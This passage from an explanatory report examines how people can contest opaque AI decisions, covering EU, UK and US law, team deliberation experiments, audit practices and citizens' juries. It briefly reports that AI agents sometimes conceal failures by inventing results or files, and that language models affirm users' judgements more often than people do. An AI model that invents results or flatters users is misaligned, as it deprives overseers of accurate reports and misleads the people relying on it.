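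Article 86 gives a person a right to an explanation only if the decision significantly affects her in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, and only where EU law does not already provide such a right. It may therefore add little for borrowers. It could matter much more to a benefits claimant whose caseworker followed a score, since the GDPR's right to an explanation may not cover her.

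An affected person will probably have to wait for the European Union's high-risk rules to apply. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them a few days before that date. The preamble cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in areas such as employment, education, migration and essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Shumaker's *EU AI Act* lists credit scoring among the uses that moved to December 2027.

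Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main duties on high-risk systems, so lawyers could argue about whether it was postponed along with those duties. But it covers only decisions that rely on high-risk systems, and Amina can't safely count on it before December 2027. Even then, a grace period may exempt systems that were already on the market, unless their design changes significantly.

Organisations seem to need more time. Dennstädt and colleagues cite an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act. But the delay means companies can use these systems on people for another year before those people gain the protections.

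One of the amendments should make unfair patterns easier to find by allowing deployers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. European deployers will have clearer permission to use the kind of data the DWP lacked, but they will still have to obtain it.

### The records that nobody kept

A right to an explanation is of little use if the organisation that owes the explanation doesn't have the facts. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Piernot describes how this happens. An AI-supported decision may depend on a model from one company, software from another and the deployer's own rules. Deployers often log an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version, the prompt, the documents the system retrieved, the thresholds, or any later processing that shaped the result.

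Suppose Amina challenges her refusal in October, and the bank has kept only her application and the score from April. If the supplier has since replaced the model, running her application again might produce a different score, and nobody could tell whether the April score was a mistake. The bank also couldn't reliably tell her what changes to her application would have led to approval, because it would be testing a different model.

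*SCHUFA* helps Amina when a credit agency calculates scores from its own data, because the agency itself then owes her the explanation. It helps less if the bank rents software and runs it on its own customers. The bank then normally makes the decision, and she may have no claim against the supplier. Hennis argues that a company can't transfer the duty of human review to its supplier by contract. This seems right, but the contract can require the supplier to keep the records the bank needs and hand them over.

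The AI Act only partly solves this. Article 12 requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but for most systems it doesn't list the details needed to reconstruct one person's result. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short compared with how long disputes take. For example, regulators fined Uber in 2026 for events that began eight years earlier.

To be able to answer Amina, a bank should store the data used, the exact model version, the score, the threshold, the employee's reasons and any later changes for as long as she can bring a claim. It should also make sure that it or the supplier can still run that version of the model.

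### Britain permits more automation

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with new rules that have applied since February 2026. EU law bans solely automated decisions with significant effects unless an exception applies. British law now generally allows them but requires safeguards, with stricter limits if the decision uses sensitive data such as health records.

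A British bank may therefore refuse Amina automatically without showing that a contract required it or that she explicitly consented. It must tell her about the decision, let her respond, and let her obtain human intervention and contest the result. In practice, Article 22 would give her much the same opportunities in Germany. The bigger difference is that the British bank has less to justify before it automates its decisions.

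The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Anyone applying that test must consider how far the decision depended on profiling, and ministers can make further rules about what counts as meaningful involvement. This could prevent a company from relying on token reviewers, but it could also let a future government lower the standard.

When the DWP's model flags a claimant's request for a benefit advance, the safeguards offer her little, because a refusal isn't solely automated if an employee genuinely reviews her file. She can challenge the employee's reasons, but this law gives her no right to find out why the model flagged her request.

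### The Houston teachers

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. People can sometimes rely on the Constitution, which forbids the government from taking a person's liberty or property without *due process* (fair procedures). A secure public job can count as property.

Houston's school district rated teachers partly by scores from a program called EVAAS, which estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. Teachers could lose their jobs over low scores. SAS, the company that owned the program, treated its method as a trade secret, and teachers could not check their scores. The district conceded that mistakes could happen but would not promptly correct one teacher's score, because recalculating it might change everyone else's.

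In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial. He found that they had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation of their EVAAS scores". The district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on such scores as long as the scores could not be verified.

The judge did not order SAS to reveal its secrets. He reasoned that if a public body bases serious decisions on a secret algorithm and this denies people due process, the right remedy is to strike down the policy and let the company keep its secret. The public body then has to find another way to decide. This can be more useful to affected people than an explanation, because the public body bears the consequences of using a score it can't defend.

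But the ruling was only about checking the calculation. A district could let an independent expert rerun an opaque model and confirm that it gives the same score. That might satisfy the judge's concern about arithmetic, but a teacher would still not know whether the score measured good teaching. The judge rejected the teachers' other claim, that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational basis for decisions.

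Due process applies to governments, so Amina would have to rely on credit laws against a private American bank. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to the specific main reasons for the refusal. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets her dispute errors in her credit file, which the credit reporting agency normally has to investigate within 30 days. Neither law gives her a general right to have a person reconsider the loan.

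### A challenge that doesn't need a trace

Suppose the credit agency's file says Amina owes €5,000, but she has already repaid €3,500 of it. She can win without knowing how the model works, as long as she can do several ordinary things.

She needs to see the *inputs*. The GDPR entitles her to a copy of her personal data, which would reveal the old debt. She also needs to know the *standard* the bank applied, such as the score it requires and how it treats recent repayments. Without that, she can't tell which facts matter. Then she must be able to submit *new evidence*, here a letter from the lender she repaid.

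Somebody has to make a second decision using that evidence. The GDPR lets the bank use its own employee, who may be reluctant to contradict a colleague or the system. A stronger procedure would give the corrected file to somebody who hasn't seen the first result and has the power to grant the loan. The second decision also needs a deadline. The GDPR generally gives organisations one month to respond to such requests, and up to three months for complicated ones, which may be too slow if Amina needs the money for rent.

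Finally, she needs a *remedy*. The agency should correct the debt and notify lenders that received the old figure, and the bank should reconsider her application. If the agency records everyone's repayments late, it should fix the delay for everyone. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) likewise wants remedies to correct both individual outcomes and the rules behind them. Where nobody can explain an individual decision, he recommends short letters giving reasons in plain language, published principles for the system, and a second look with a published timetable.

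Abiri relies on research showing that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when authorities explain them and listen. That acceptance has some value, but a polite letter could also persuade people to accept wrong decisions. An organisation should therefore record how many challenges succeed and check some of the refusals that nobody challenged.

This procedure works best when the data contain a factual error. If Amina's data are correct and she objects that the model gives too much weight to a new job, no letter from a lender will help. She would need evidence about what happens to other applicants, but she has no right to see their files.

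People can sometimes get around this by pooling their data. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from a court summons, sets out a new collective claim against Uber over automated pay and ride allocation. Drivers had used access requests to obtain records of their own trips, and WIE International gave these to economists at the consultancy Oxera. They preliminarily estimate that 48% of the drivers in the Dutch data came to earn less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year. The claimants commissioned this estimate and no court has ruled on it, but it shows how individual access rights can produce evidence of a pattern without anyone examining the model.

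### Who can use the rules?

Some AI rules create a duty without giving the affected person any way to enforce it. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an *agency duty*, which officials owe within their own institution, from a right that a person can invoke. The study draws on 49 governance documents from 19 American states and interviews with nine members of North Carolina's AI council. North Carolina tells its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but the same document says it creates no enforceable right. If an agency fails to notify someone, that person has no right to enforce in court and may never learn of the failure.

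Such duties are also easy to remove. A 2024 federal memorandum required American agencies to give people notice, a way to opt out, human review and an appeal. Its April 2025 replacement kept appeals and human oversight but dropped notice and the opt-out. An appeal is much less useful to people who don't know AI was involved.

New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor compares how often the tool selects different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no pass mark and doesn't require employers to stop using a tool after a bad result. A rejected applicant can't use the law to have her application reconsidered, but she might use the published ratio in a discrimination claim. This fits Gaikwad and colleagues' description of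 a scheme that leaves remedies to other mechanisms.

A job applicant may not find an audit to cite. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers after New York City's law on automated hiring tools took effect and found only 18 published audits. They could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools.

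Canada's federal government publishes a register of the AI systems it uses. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a study that describes the register as offering visibility without contestability. A journalist or member of parliament can use the register to ask why a department runs a system. Under a separate directive, departments must explain automated decisions and offer people recourse. Someone whose application a department refused may learn from the register that a system exists, but has to use another procedure to get the file reopened.

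## How can teams and organisations judge opaque results together?

Serious decisions often fall to teams, such as juries and admissions committees, partly because several people may notice what one person misses. But a team won't automatically catch an AI's mistakes. In one experiment, groups that discussed an AI's advice followed it more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. Teams have a better chance of catching mistakes if members judge a case separately before they compare views, and if the organisation checks results across many cases.

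### Agreeing on what a score means

Suppose a benefits office uses a model to choose existing claims for review. The model gives Daniel, a self-employed decorator, a score of 0.82 out of 1 and no reasons. A caseworker, a fraud specialist and a team leader have to decide whether to suspend his payments.

The team may start with different ideas of what a score of 0.82 means. The caseworker takes it as an 82% chance of fraud, while the specialist thinks it only puts Daniel near the top of a list. The team leader looks up earlier claims. Among the last 200 that scored above 0.8, staff found a reporting error in 60, and only 10 of those were fraud. A claim like Daniel's has roughly a 30% chance of containing an error and a 5% chance of being fraudulent. If the team skipped this step, they might all agree to suspend him while disagreeing widely about how likely he was to be guilty.

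Next they ask what evidence is relevant to the decision. Daniel's bank statement shows two payments of £400 from the same person, which he did not report as earnings. The payments could be wages, or a friend could be repaying a loan. The specialist says the high score makes them look worse. But the score may already reflect the same payments, so the team could be counting one piece of evidence twice.

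Each member then says what would change their mind. Mitchell and colleagues recommend asking reviewers this at high-stakes moments, along with what assumption their approval rests on. The caseworker would drop the matter if Daniel had earlier sent the same person £800. The specialist would treat the money as earnings if there were an invoice for it. A member who can't name any evidence that would change their mind may be deferring to the score.

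Finally, they write down a joint reason for acting. They will ask Daniel about the two payments, because claimants must report their earnings and his file does not show what the money was for. They will keep paying him in the meantime. This *shared interpretation* gives the office a justification that Daniel can dispute and a manager can examine, but it does not explain the score. The model may have selected Daniel because he moved house, so they should not suggest in the record that the model "found" the payments. Mathematicians who rework an AI proof into one they can follow also produce their own argument, though, unlike the office, they may already know from a proof checker that the result is right.

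A reason that a team reaches together can still be a rationalisation. Three officials who have been told to look for something odd will find it in many people's bank statements. If a quarter of randomly chosen claims also showed unexplained payments, Daniel's two payments would be a fair reason to ask a question but a poor reason to suspect him. The team can only find out how common such payments are by examining some claims that the model did not select.

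### Groups follow the machine more

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested how groups use a risk score when nobody tells them how to discuss it. People recruited online predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. They saw a short profile of each defendant and the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial tool that several American states have used. The study compared 93 people who decided alone with 92 groups of two or three who discussed each case in a chat room until they agreed.

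| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Made a correct prediction | 55.3% | 57.8% |
| Followed COMPAS when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Followed COMPAS when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |

The difference in overall accuracy could easily be due to chance. Groups accepted more of both the good and the bad advice, and the gains and losses nearly cancelled out because COMPAS was right about only 57% of the defendants in the pool. With a more accurate tool, the same habit would have made the groups appear to have good judgment.

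The chat logs show two possible reasons why groups followed the tool. Some groups began by discussing its prediction, which may have anchored the rest of the discussion. Others used it to settle arguments. "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine," one participant wrote. Settling arguments this way lets the tool decide the cases that people find most doubtful. It also leaves the group without a reason of its own, because its members can say only that they disagreed and the tool predicted one of the two answers.

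Discussion did have some benefits. Individuals were right about Black defendants 48.4% of the time, 14 points less often than about white defendants, while the gap for groups was 1.8 points. Other measures of fairness showed no reliable difference. Groups were also more confident than individuals when they correctly overruled the tool. They gave the tool more of the credit for correct predictions but did not blame it significantly more for wrong ones.

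Putting together people who think differently may not make a group's decisions more accurate. Chiang's team identified 13 groups whose members had shown opposing habits of judgement in earlier predictions made alone. These groups followed COMPAS 60% of the time, compared with 75% for the others, but they were not reliably more accurate. Relying less on a machine improves decisions only if the advice people reject is wrong. Thirteen groups are too few to settle whether mixing people in this way helps.

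### Adding somebody to object

A traditional way to keep a group from agreeing too easily is to appoint a devil's advocate, a member who argues against the group regardless of their own view. People often do this badly because they don't believe what they are arguing, and they may worry that colleagues will resent them. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave the role to a language model, GPT-3.5, in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*.

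The 350 participants again predicted reoffending, this time in 120 groups. Each person made a prediction alone, saw a risk model's prediction and then joined the group discussion, after which the majority decided. The researchers had trained the model on data that excluded Black defendants with relatively few earlier offences. In the experiment, the model was right in only 37.5% of cases involving such defendants, compared with 62.5% of the other cases.

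One experiment compared groups that had no devil's advocate with groups that had one of four versions. The devil's advocate opposed either the risk model's prediction or the majority's first opinion, and it either posed three short challenges at the start or took part throughout the discussion. Only the version that opposed the model's prediction throughout made groups significantly more accurate than those without a devil's advocate. This result is fragile because the improvement was small and barely reached statistical significance, and testing four versions made a chance finding more likely.

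No version of the devil's advocate significantly reduced how often groups followed the risk model when it was wrong. The improvement came mainly on the kinds of cases the model had been trained on, so the devil's advocate did not reliably protect the people whom the model served worst. It had access to the risk model's predictions but no information about the gap in the model's training data. A human critic who knew about that gap could have told the group in which cases to doubt the model. Teams therefore have good reason to ask the developer which kinds of people were missing from the data, instead of relying on general scepticism.

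The groups that performed best rated their own performance lowest, and they found their teammates' information less useful than groups without a devil's advocate did. A manager who judged meetings by participants' satisfaction would probably have removed the version that helped. Participants also mocked or ignored the devil's advocate when it kept repeating itself or asking for facts that nobody had. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a paper on the same idea, treats timing as one of the main design problems, because current systems don't fully understand how a discussion is going.

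### Arguing with the AI itself

*Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested a method similar to the discussion of Daniel's claim, but with one person and one AI, so it did not directly measure how colleagues influence each other. The 153 participants predicted whether applicants would get into an American graduate programme. The deliberation group first stated how much each fact, such as an applicant's grades, raised or lowered the chance of admission. They then saw the AI's weights and could argue with it about the differences. A second group made a prediction and then saw the AI's prediction with an ordinary explanation, and a third worked without AI.

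People predicted correctly 59.8% of the time after deliberation, compared with 52.4% after seeing the ordinary explanation. The accuracy of people working alone did not differ reliably from either figure. When the AI was wrong, people followed it 47% of the time after deliberation and 65% after an explanation. They rejected correct advice about equally often in both conditions.

Breaking the result into parts also exposed a bias. The AI raised an applicant's chances by 11 points for coming from the United States and lowered them by 4 for coming from Asia. Of the 48 people who deliberated, 15 identified biases in the AI's output, and some asked why a person's country should matter. A participant who learns only that the AI recommends rejection can't see that country affected the recommendation.

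The researchers chose difficult cases on which the AI was right only half the time, so a method that made people follow it less was likely to help. They acknowledge that the result may not hold for a more accurate AI. Deliberation was also slow, taking a median of 236 seconds per decision, compared with 33 for the ordinary explanation. For an official who decides 100 cases a day, the difference would add more than five hours of work, so an office would have to save this method for the cases that matter most.

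The AI followed a formula that moved it towards the participant's view when the system rated the participant's argument as strong or when the AI's own prediction was uncertain. A reviewer may therefore be wrong even if the AI comes to agree with her. Facts she can check during the conversation, such as how an applicant's grades compare with everyone else's, are better evidence than the AI's agreement.

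### How several people make one mistake

An organisation that adds reviewers usually hopes that their mistakes will differ. Teams can lose that advantage in several ways.

When people judge results together, one risk is conformity, where someone changes a correct answer because everyone else, including machines, seems sure. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) gave people advice from one, three or five AIs on prediction tasks about income and dating. Three AIs improved accuracy over one, from about 71% to 74% on the income task, but five were not reliably better than one. In most conditions, people became more confident after getting advice, regardless of how many AIs gave it. Some people who saw advice from three AIs said they changed their answer when all three disagreed with them. That is sensible if the AIs make different mistakes, but if they learned from the same data, their agreement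 may be little stronger as evidence than one AI's opinion.

Rank creates a similar problem. If the team leader opens the meeting by saying that Daniel looks guilty, the caseworker has to contradict her boss as well as the score. None of these experiments can show how strong this effect is in a real office. The members of Chiang's groups were anonymous strangers who would never work together again, so they had no careers to protect. A team can still take the simple precaution of having everyone write down a view before the meeting and letting the most junior person speak first.

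Reviewers can also make the same error without influencing each other if they rely on the same faulty source. Mitchell's team cites research in which experienced developers who supervised coding agents treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. If two developers approve a change only because the tests passed, the second approval adds no further check. The same problem arises when two officials separately paste a file into the same chatbot and receive the same bad summary.

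### When is a second opinion worth having?

The EU's AI Act requires at least two competent people to separately verify a match from some remote identification systems before the deployer acts on it. Such a system might, for example, match a face in a station to a watchlist. EU or national law can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the check disproportionate, so the rule may not apply in some of the places where a false match does most harm.

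How much a second reviewer helps depends on why the first one makes mistakes. Suppose a system produces 1,000 false matches, and each reviewer wrongly confirms 100 of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second reviewer will confirm only about 10 of the 100 that the first confirmed. But if 80 of those 100 are look-alikes who would fool anyone, both reviewers will confirm all 80, and the second check will remove about a fifth of the errors instead of nine tenths.

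Requiring two people to agree also means that more true matches are rejected. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of the true matches, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will reject 19%, because either can block a match. This is acceptable if a false match could lead to an arrest, but not if the system is being used to find a missing child.

Working separately helps less if both reviewers start from the same AI result. Someone who sees two photographs labelled as a match may look for similarities and overlook differences. The deployer could show each reviewer the camera image and several similar faces, without revealing which one the system chose. A reviewer who picks the same face then adds information that didn't come from the system.

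*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studied a procedure built on this idea. A person and an AI judge a case without seeing each other's answer. If they agree, the organisation accepts the answer, and if they disagree, a second person decides. The researchers compared this with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice before deciding. They used more than 41,000 earlier decisions from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnoses and judgements about fake videos.

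The separate judgements were more accurate in all ten datasets, by an average of about 4.5 percentage points. The gain came from how the two procedures handled disagreement. People who disagreed with correct AI advice adopted it only 34% of the time, while an independent second person sided with a correct AI 71% of the time. In a dataset of expert dermatologists, explaining the AI's advice did not improve accuracy over giving the advice alone, but the separate procedure raised it by 3 points.

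When the AI was wrong, the procedure did worse by about 12 points. People who had already reached a correct view kept it 80% of the time despite wrong advice, but the second person rejected the wrong answer only 47% of the time. This is probably because cases that mislead an AI are often hard for people too, so even separate reviewers don't make fully independent mistakes. The procedure did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. An organisation that worries mainly about rare and disastrous AI errors might reasonably choose a different one.

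Whether the procedure beats the AI working alone depends on how accurate the AI and the people are. Assume that everyone's mistakes are unrelated, the AI is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, and each person is right 70% of the time. The procedure corrects an AI error only if both people get the case right, which happens in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the 200 errors, or 98 cases. It spoils a correct AI answer only if both people get it wrong, which happens in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the other 800, or 72 cases. Accuracy therefore rises from 80% to 82.6%. If the AI were right 90% of the time, the same people would correct 49 errors and introduce 81, so accuracy would fall. In Berger and colleagues' data, the only task on which the procedure did worse than AI advice with explanations was spotting fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right 51% of the time, barely better than chance.

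The procedure takes more staff time than giving one person AI advice, because 22% to 49% of cases needed a second person. But since most cases need only one person, an office can reserve its most experienced people for the disagreements. The least accurate third of reviewers did 17 points better with a highly accurate second person than with AI advice. The procedure also reduces deference to rank, since the junior person has to judge before the senior one speaks.

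The procedure helps accountability mainly because at least one person reaches every accepted answer without seeing the AI's, and that person can be asked for reasons that do not depend on the model. But the researchers recombined old decisions rather than running the procedure in a workplace. A real second reviewer would know that a colleague and the AI had disagreed, and might guess which of them had given which answer. Also, when the first person and the AI make the same error, no second reviewer checks it. There would be 60 such errors in the calculation above, so the office should have someone examine a sample of the cases on which the first person and the AI agreed.

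### What the organisation has to arrange

A team can discuss Daniel's claim carefully only if its members have the authority to reject the referral and the time to read the file. If the office suspends payments until the team reaches a decision, it in effect follows the score whenever the members can't agree, as some of Chiang's groups did. The office could instead continue the payments by default, so that anyone who wants to stop them has to give a reason.

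Records should cover agreement as well as dissent. Minutes often note only objections, which makes unanimous decisions look safe. If the office keeps everyone's first judgement, it can count how often reviewers were wrong on the same decisions. If two reviewers each got 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong, about 10 shared errors would suggest unrelated mistakes, while 60 would suggest that both were relying on the same thing, which the office could then look for. Comparing first judgements with final ones would also show whether discussion tends to move people towards the right answer or just towards the score.

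Mitchell and colleagues suggest further signs that review is weakening. Reviewers may take less time while approving as much as before, spend no longer on complicated cases than on simple ones, or stop asking for extra information when the stakes rise. Unlike tests with planted errors, these signs don't require anyone to know the right answer. But they can mislead, because a reviewer may speed up by becoming more skilled, and people who know a manager is timing them can leave a file open while doing something else.

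The office also needs to decide in advance when to stop using the model. Say it reviews 100 high-scoring claims a month and normally finds errors in about 30. By chance alone, it would find 20 or fewer about once in five years, so that result should trigger an investigation. A count of 15 or fewer would occur by chance less than once in a thousand months, and the office could agree to suspend the model immediately in that case. People who set such limits only after a bad month will be tempted to explain the result away. A single serious harm, such as wrongly leaving a family without income, should also trigger a review, whatever the monthly figure.

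After an incident, reviewers should reconstruct what each person could see and do at the time. Otherwise the inquiry may blame only the last person who signed off, making them a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. For AI agents, Mitchell's team recommends comparing the agent's summary of its work with the raw record of its actions, since agents sometimes conceal failures by inventing results or files. Reviewers should also check how many similar cases went wrong in the same way without anybody noticing.

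Colleagues who built their routines around a model may be the last to notice its faults. An outside auditor can redo a random sample of decisions, including uncontested ones, and test whether the stopping rule would actually stop the model from being used. The auditor needs to have access to the original files and to report to someone other than the manager who bought the system.

### Distrust, relationships or a better screen?

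The legal scholar Johann Laux offers a theory that fits many of these arrangements. Human overseers are fallible because they may lack competence or have harmful incentives, so Laux borrows the idea of *institutionalised distrust* from democratic theory. Democracies limit terms of office, divide power and let courts review decisions because they don't assume that officials will be wise and honest. People can trust the system more because it doesn't depend on trusting any one person. Laux applies this to AI oversight through principles such as requiring overseers to justify what they do, making decisions collectively and limiting how long anyone serves.

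He also distinguishes oversight that forms part of a decision from oversight that corrects one afterwards. The team deciding about Daniel does the first kind, and mainly needs time and information before it acts. An auditor who reopens the file does the second, and mainly needs independence from the people who acted.

In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that discussions of oversight focus too much on the relationship between one person and one machine. In her relational theory, people develop and exercise expertise through their dealings with others. A caseworker learns to recognise a suspicious payment partly by asking colleagues, hearing claimants' explanations and finding out from developers what the model doesn't take into account. Oversight therefore depends on the relationships that professionals who use a system have with each other, with its developers and with the people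 affected.

Banks worries that AI will weaken these relationships. A precise score or a fluent answer may make asking a colleague seem unnecessary. She cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that did this. Someone who gets used to such agreement may find a colleague's criticism harder to take. This prediction is plausible for courts, hospitals and newsrooms, though the study did not follow professionals at work over time.

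Other researchers expect more from the interface. *Co-Explainers* (Herrera, García and colleagues, 2026) proposes systems that explain a result, take feedback, revise their explanations and pass serious problems to whoever is responsible. The systems would give a regulator and a claimant different explanations and keep records of the exchange. This is a proposed framework, and the researchers have not tested whether it reduces harm.

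The disagreement is partly about emphasis, since Banks accepts that design matters, and Herrera and colleagues say their systems cannot reduce harm in isolation. But the disagreement affects how an office spends its money. Laux's approach implies that even an excellent explanation won't help if the reviewer's bonus depends on clearing files. Banks's implies that a very good conversational explainer could make things worse if it replaced a conversation in which a colleague would have said the result looked wrong.

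The experiments partly support both sides. Ma's interface did make people less likely to follow wrong advice, so interface design matters. Chiang's first experiment suggests that having a group consider a score together is not enough, and Banks needs to say more about relationships that encourage deference. She does say that professionals must keep up their relationships even when these involve conflict. The second experiment weakly supports this, since the most argumentative groups were the most accurate, though they enjoyed it least.

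Distrust and close working relationships can also conflict. People may stop admitting doubts when they know that every disagreement goes on file, but they may also stop checking if they like their colleagues. Teams can ease this conflict by having members judge separately before talking freely, then leaving later checks to somebody outside the team. The office should also make clear that changing one's mind in the discussion is normal and will not count against anyone.

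### A decision record

Here is how the team might record its decision about Daniel, whose case is invented. The office mixes high-scoring claims with randomly chosen ones, so the caseworker and the specialist could make their first judgements without knowing whether the model had selected him.

| Entry | What the team wrote |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | Whether to continue, question or suspend Daniel's payments. 3 December 2026. |
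| AI result | Review model, version 4.2, score 0.82. The model gives no reasons, and we do not know why it selected this claim. |
| What the result means | Of the last 200 claims scoring above 0.8, 60 contained a reporting error. Ten of those were fraud. |
| First judgements, written separately | Caseworker, without the score: ask about the payments. Fraud specialist, without the score: suspend. Team leader, with the score: ask about the payments. |
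| Evidence | Two payments of £400 from the same person in September. Daniel did not report them as earnings. |
| What we don't know | Whether he was paid for work or a friend repaid a loan. We have no bank statements from before September. |
| What would change our minds | An earlier transfer of £800 from Daniel to this person would close the matter. An invoice for the work would show that the money was earnings. |
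| Decision and reason | Keep paying, and ask Daniel to explain the payments by 17 December. Claimants must report earnings, and the file does not show what this money was for. The score is not evidence against him. |
| Disagreement | The specialist would suspend now, because the office may struggle to recover an overpayment. The others think that a month without income would harm Daniel more than a possible overpayment would harm the office. |
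| Who answers for this | The team leader. She could have rejected the referral, and the team spent 25 minutes on the file. |
| What we tell Daniel | A model selected his claim for review. We list the two payments, explain how to send evidence, and say that an officer outside this team will reconsider the decision if he challenges it. |
| Follow-up | The caseworker reviews his reply on 18 December and enters the outcome in the monthly count, whether or not she finds an error. |

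## What can affected people and citizens decide about a system they cannot inspect?

Claimants and other citizens could help decide whether a benefits office should score claimants at all, and how many honest people it may question for each fraud it finds. They could do this mostly without seeing inside the model, but organisations have often asked for their views and then decided alone. In Daniel's case, managers had settled both matters before anyone opened his file. The team that handled his claim could choose to keep paying him while it asked about two payments, but it had no say in the earlier decisions.

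### Questions that don't need the code

If the office consults a panel of claimants before it uses the model, the panel will need some facts that only technical work can supply, but those facts do not settle the main decisions.

| Question | What technical work can supply | What people still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Should the office use a model? | How it compares with caseworkers and random checks | Whether the gain justifies the intrusion |
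| What should it be for? | Which purposes the data could support | Whether to look for overpayments or for people who miss out on benefits |
| Which errors are worse? | How many errors of each kind to expect | How many needless investigations are acceptable |
| What evidence is enough? | How large a test has to be | How sure to be before the model affects real claims |
| When should the office stop? | Regular figures on errors | Which figures should end the model's use |

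Suppose that with a low threshold, the office finds 40 incorrect claims a month and investigates 200 people who did nothing wrong. With a higher threshold, it finds 25 incorrect claims and investigates 60 innocent people. A data scientist can work out these numbers, but she has no special expertise in whether finding 15 more incorrect claims justifies investigating 140 more innocent people. A claimant who has been investigated may understand the harm of an investigation better than she does.

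### Arnstein's ladder

People who discuss these questions may still have no power over the answers. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on American urban programmes, ranked kinds of participation on a ladder with eight rungs. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials only try to change what participants think. Arnstein called the next three (informing, consultation and placation) tokenism, because people can hear and be heard while officials keep the right to decide. Citizens hold real power only on the top three, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

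An office informs claimants when it lists its model in a public register, and consults them when it asks a panel for advice. The panel has power if the office needs its agreement to switch the model on. Gaikwad and colleagues note that most participatory AI projects only inform or consult people. Fernando Delgado and colleagues, who reviewed such projects in 2023, also found mostly consultation. Mona Sloane and colleagues use the term "participation-washing" for involving people mainly to make a system look legitimate.

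Giving participants more control isn't always better. A panel with full control could approve a model that harms a group not represented on it. Taxpayers also have an interest in benefit spending, and elected politicians can claim to represent everyone. But organisers should at least say how much control participants will have, so that people can decide whether taking part is worth their time.

### Two juries and four decisions

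*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes the results of two citizens' juries, held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019, that considered whether AI systems should explain themselves even if that makes them less accurate. Each jury had 18 members, who met for five days and received £500 plus expenses. They questioned expert witnesses, two of whom argued opposite sides, according to the Jefferson Center, the American organisation that developed citizens' juries in the 1970s.

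The jurors chose between three imaginary systems for each of four decisions. One was less accurate than a human expert, but people could trace its reasoning from start to end. Another matched the expert and revealed only which facts mattered. The last beat the expert and explained nothing. The 36 jurors voted as follows:

| Decision | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | No explanation, most accurate |
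|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Choosing job applicants to interview | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Offering offenders rehabilitation instead of court | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors' reasons concerned what each decision does to people and did not require knowing how a neural network works. A wrong stroke diagnosis can kill, and a kidney patient mainly needs to know that there is a match. A rejected job applicant can use an explanation to do better next time, and jurors doubted that there is one best person for a job. They were also more worried about biased data in recruitment and criminal justice than in the medical cases. One juror wrote that accuracy mattered less in criminal justice "because the data [are] so subjective anyway".

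The results for health care were consistent across the two cities, but those for recruitment were not. In Coventry, 14 of 18 jurors chose the partly explained system, while Manchester's jurors split evenly among all three systems. One group of 18 may therefore be a poor guide to what the wider public would decide on a closely balanced question. The organisers also selected the jurors from 451 applicants, mostly recruited through a job website, rather than by lot from the whole population. They chose them to match the population on traits such as age, education and ethnicity.

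The witnesses may also have affected the contrast between health care and the other decisions. In the health cases, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and someone who supports stroke patients. In the other cases, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, but not from rejected applicants or defendants. Van der Veer's team acknowledges that this could have changed the votes.

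The organisers also set the accuracy levels to give jurors a clear choice, not to match real systems, so the votes are a guide only where that trade-off exists. The jurors who accepted unexplained diagnoses still cared about accountability, and some asked who would be responsible if a diagnosis was wrong and the patient died.

The juries had some influence. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, helped fund them, and jurors met policymakers at a workshop that May, according to HeRC, a health data research centre. Van der Veer and colleagues say the findings informed guidance on explaining AI decisions that the regulator wrote with the Alan Turing Institute. Under that guidance, organisations should consider the context and the effects on people, which fits the juries' view that health care and criminal justice need different treatment. But the regulator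 kept full control of the text, so the juries' role was consultative.

Separate juries run by the RSA, a British charity, also wanted different safeguards for different uses. The RSA's *Public services need citizen engagement on AI* says participants wanted human oversight of AI in policing and an outside body to audit its use in hiring. An organisation that asks only whether people "want explainable AI" would miss these distinctions.

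### Amsterdam's Smart Check

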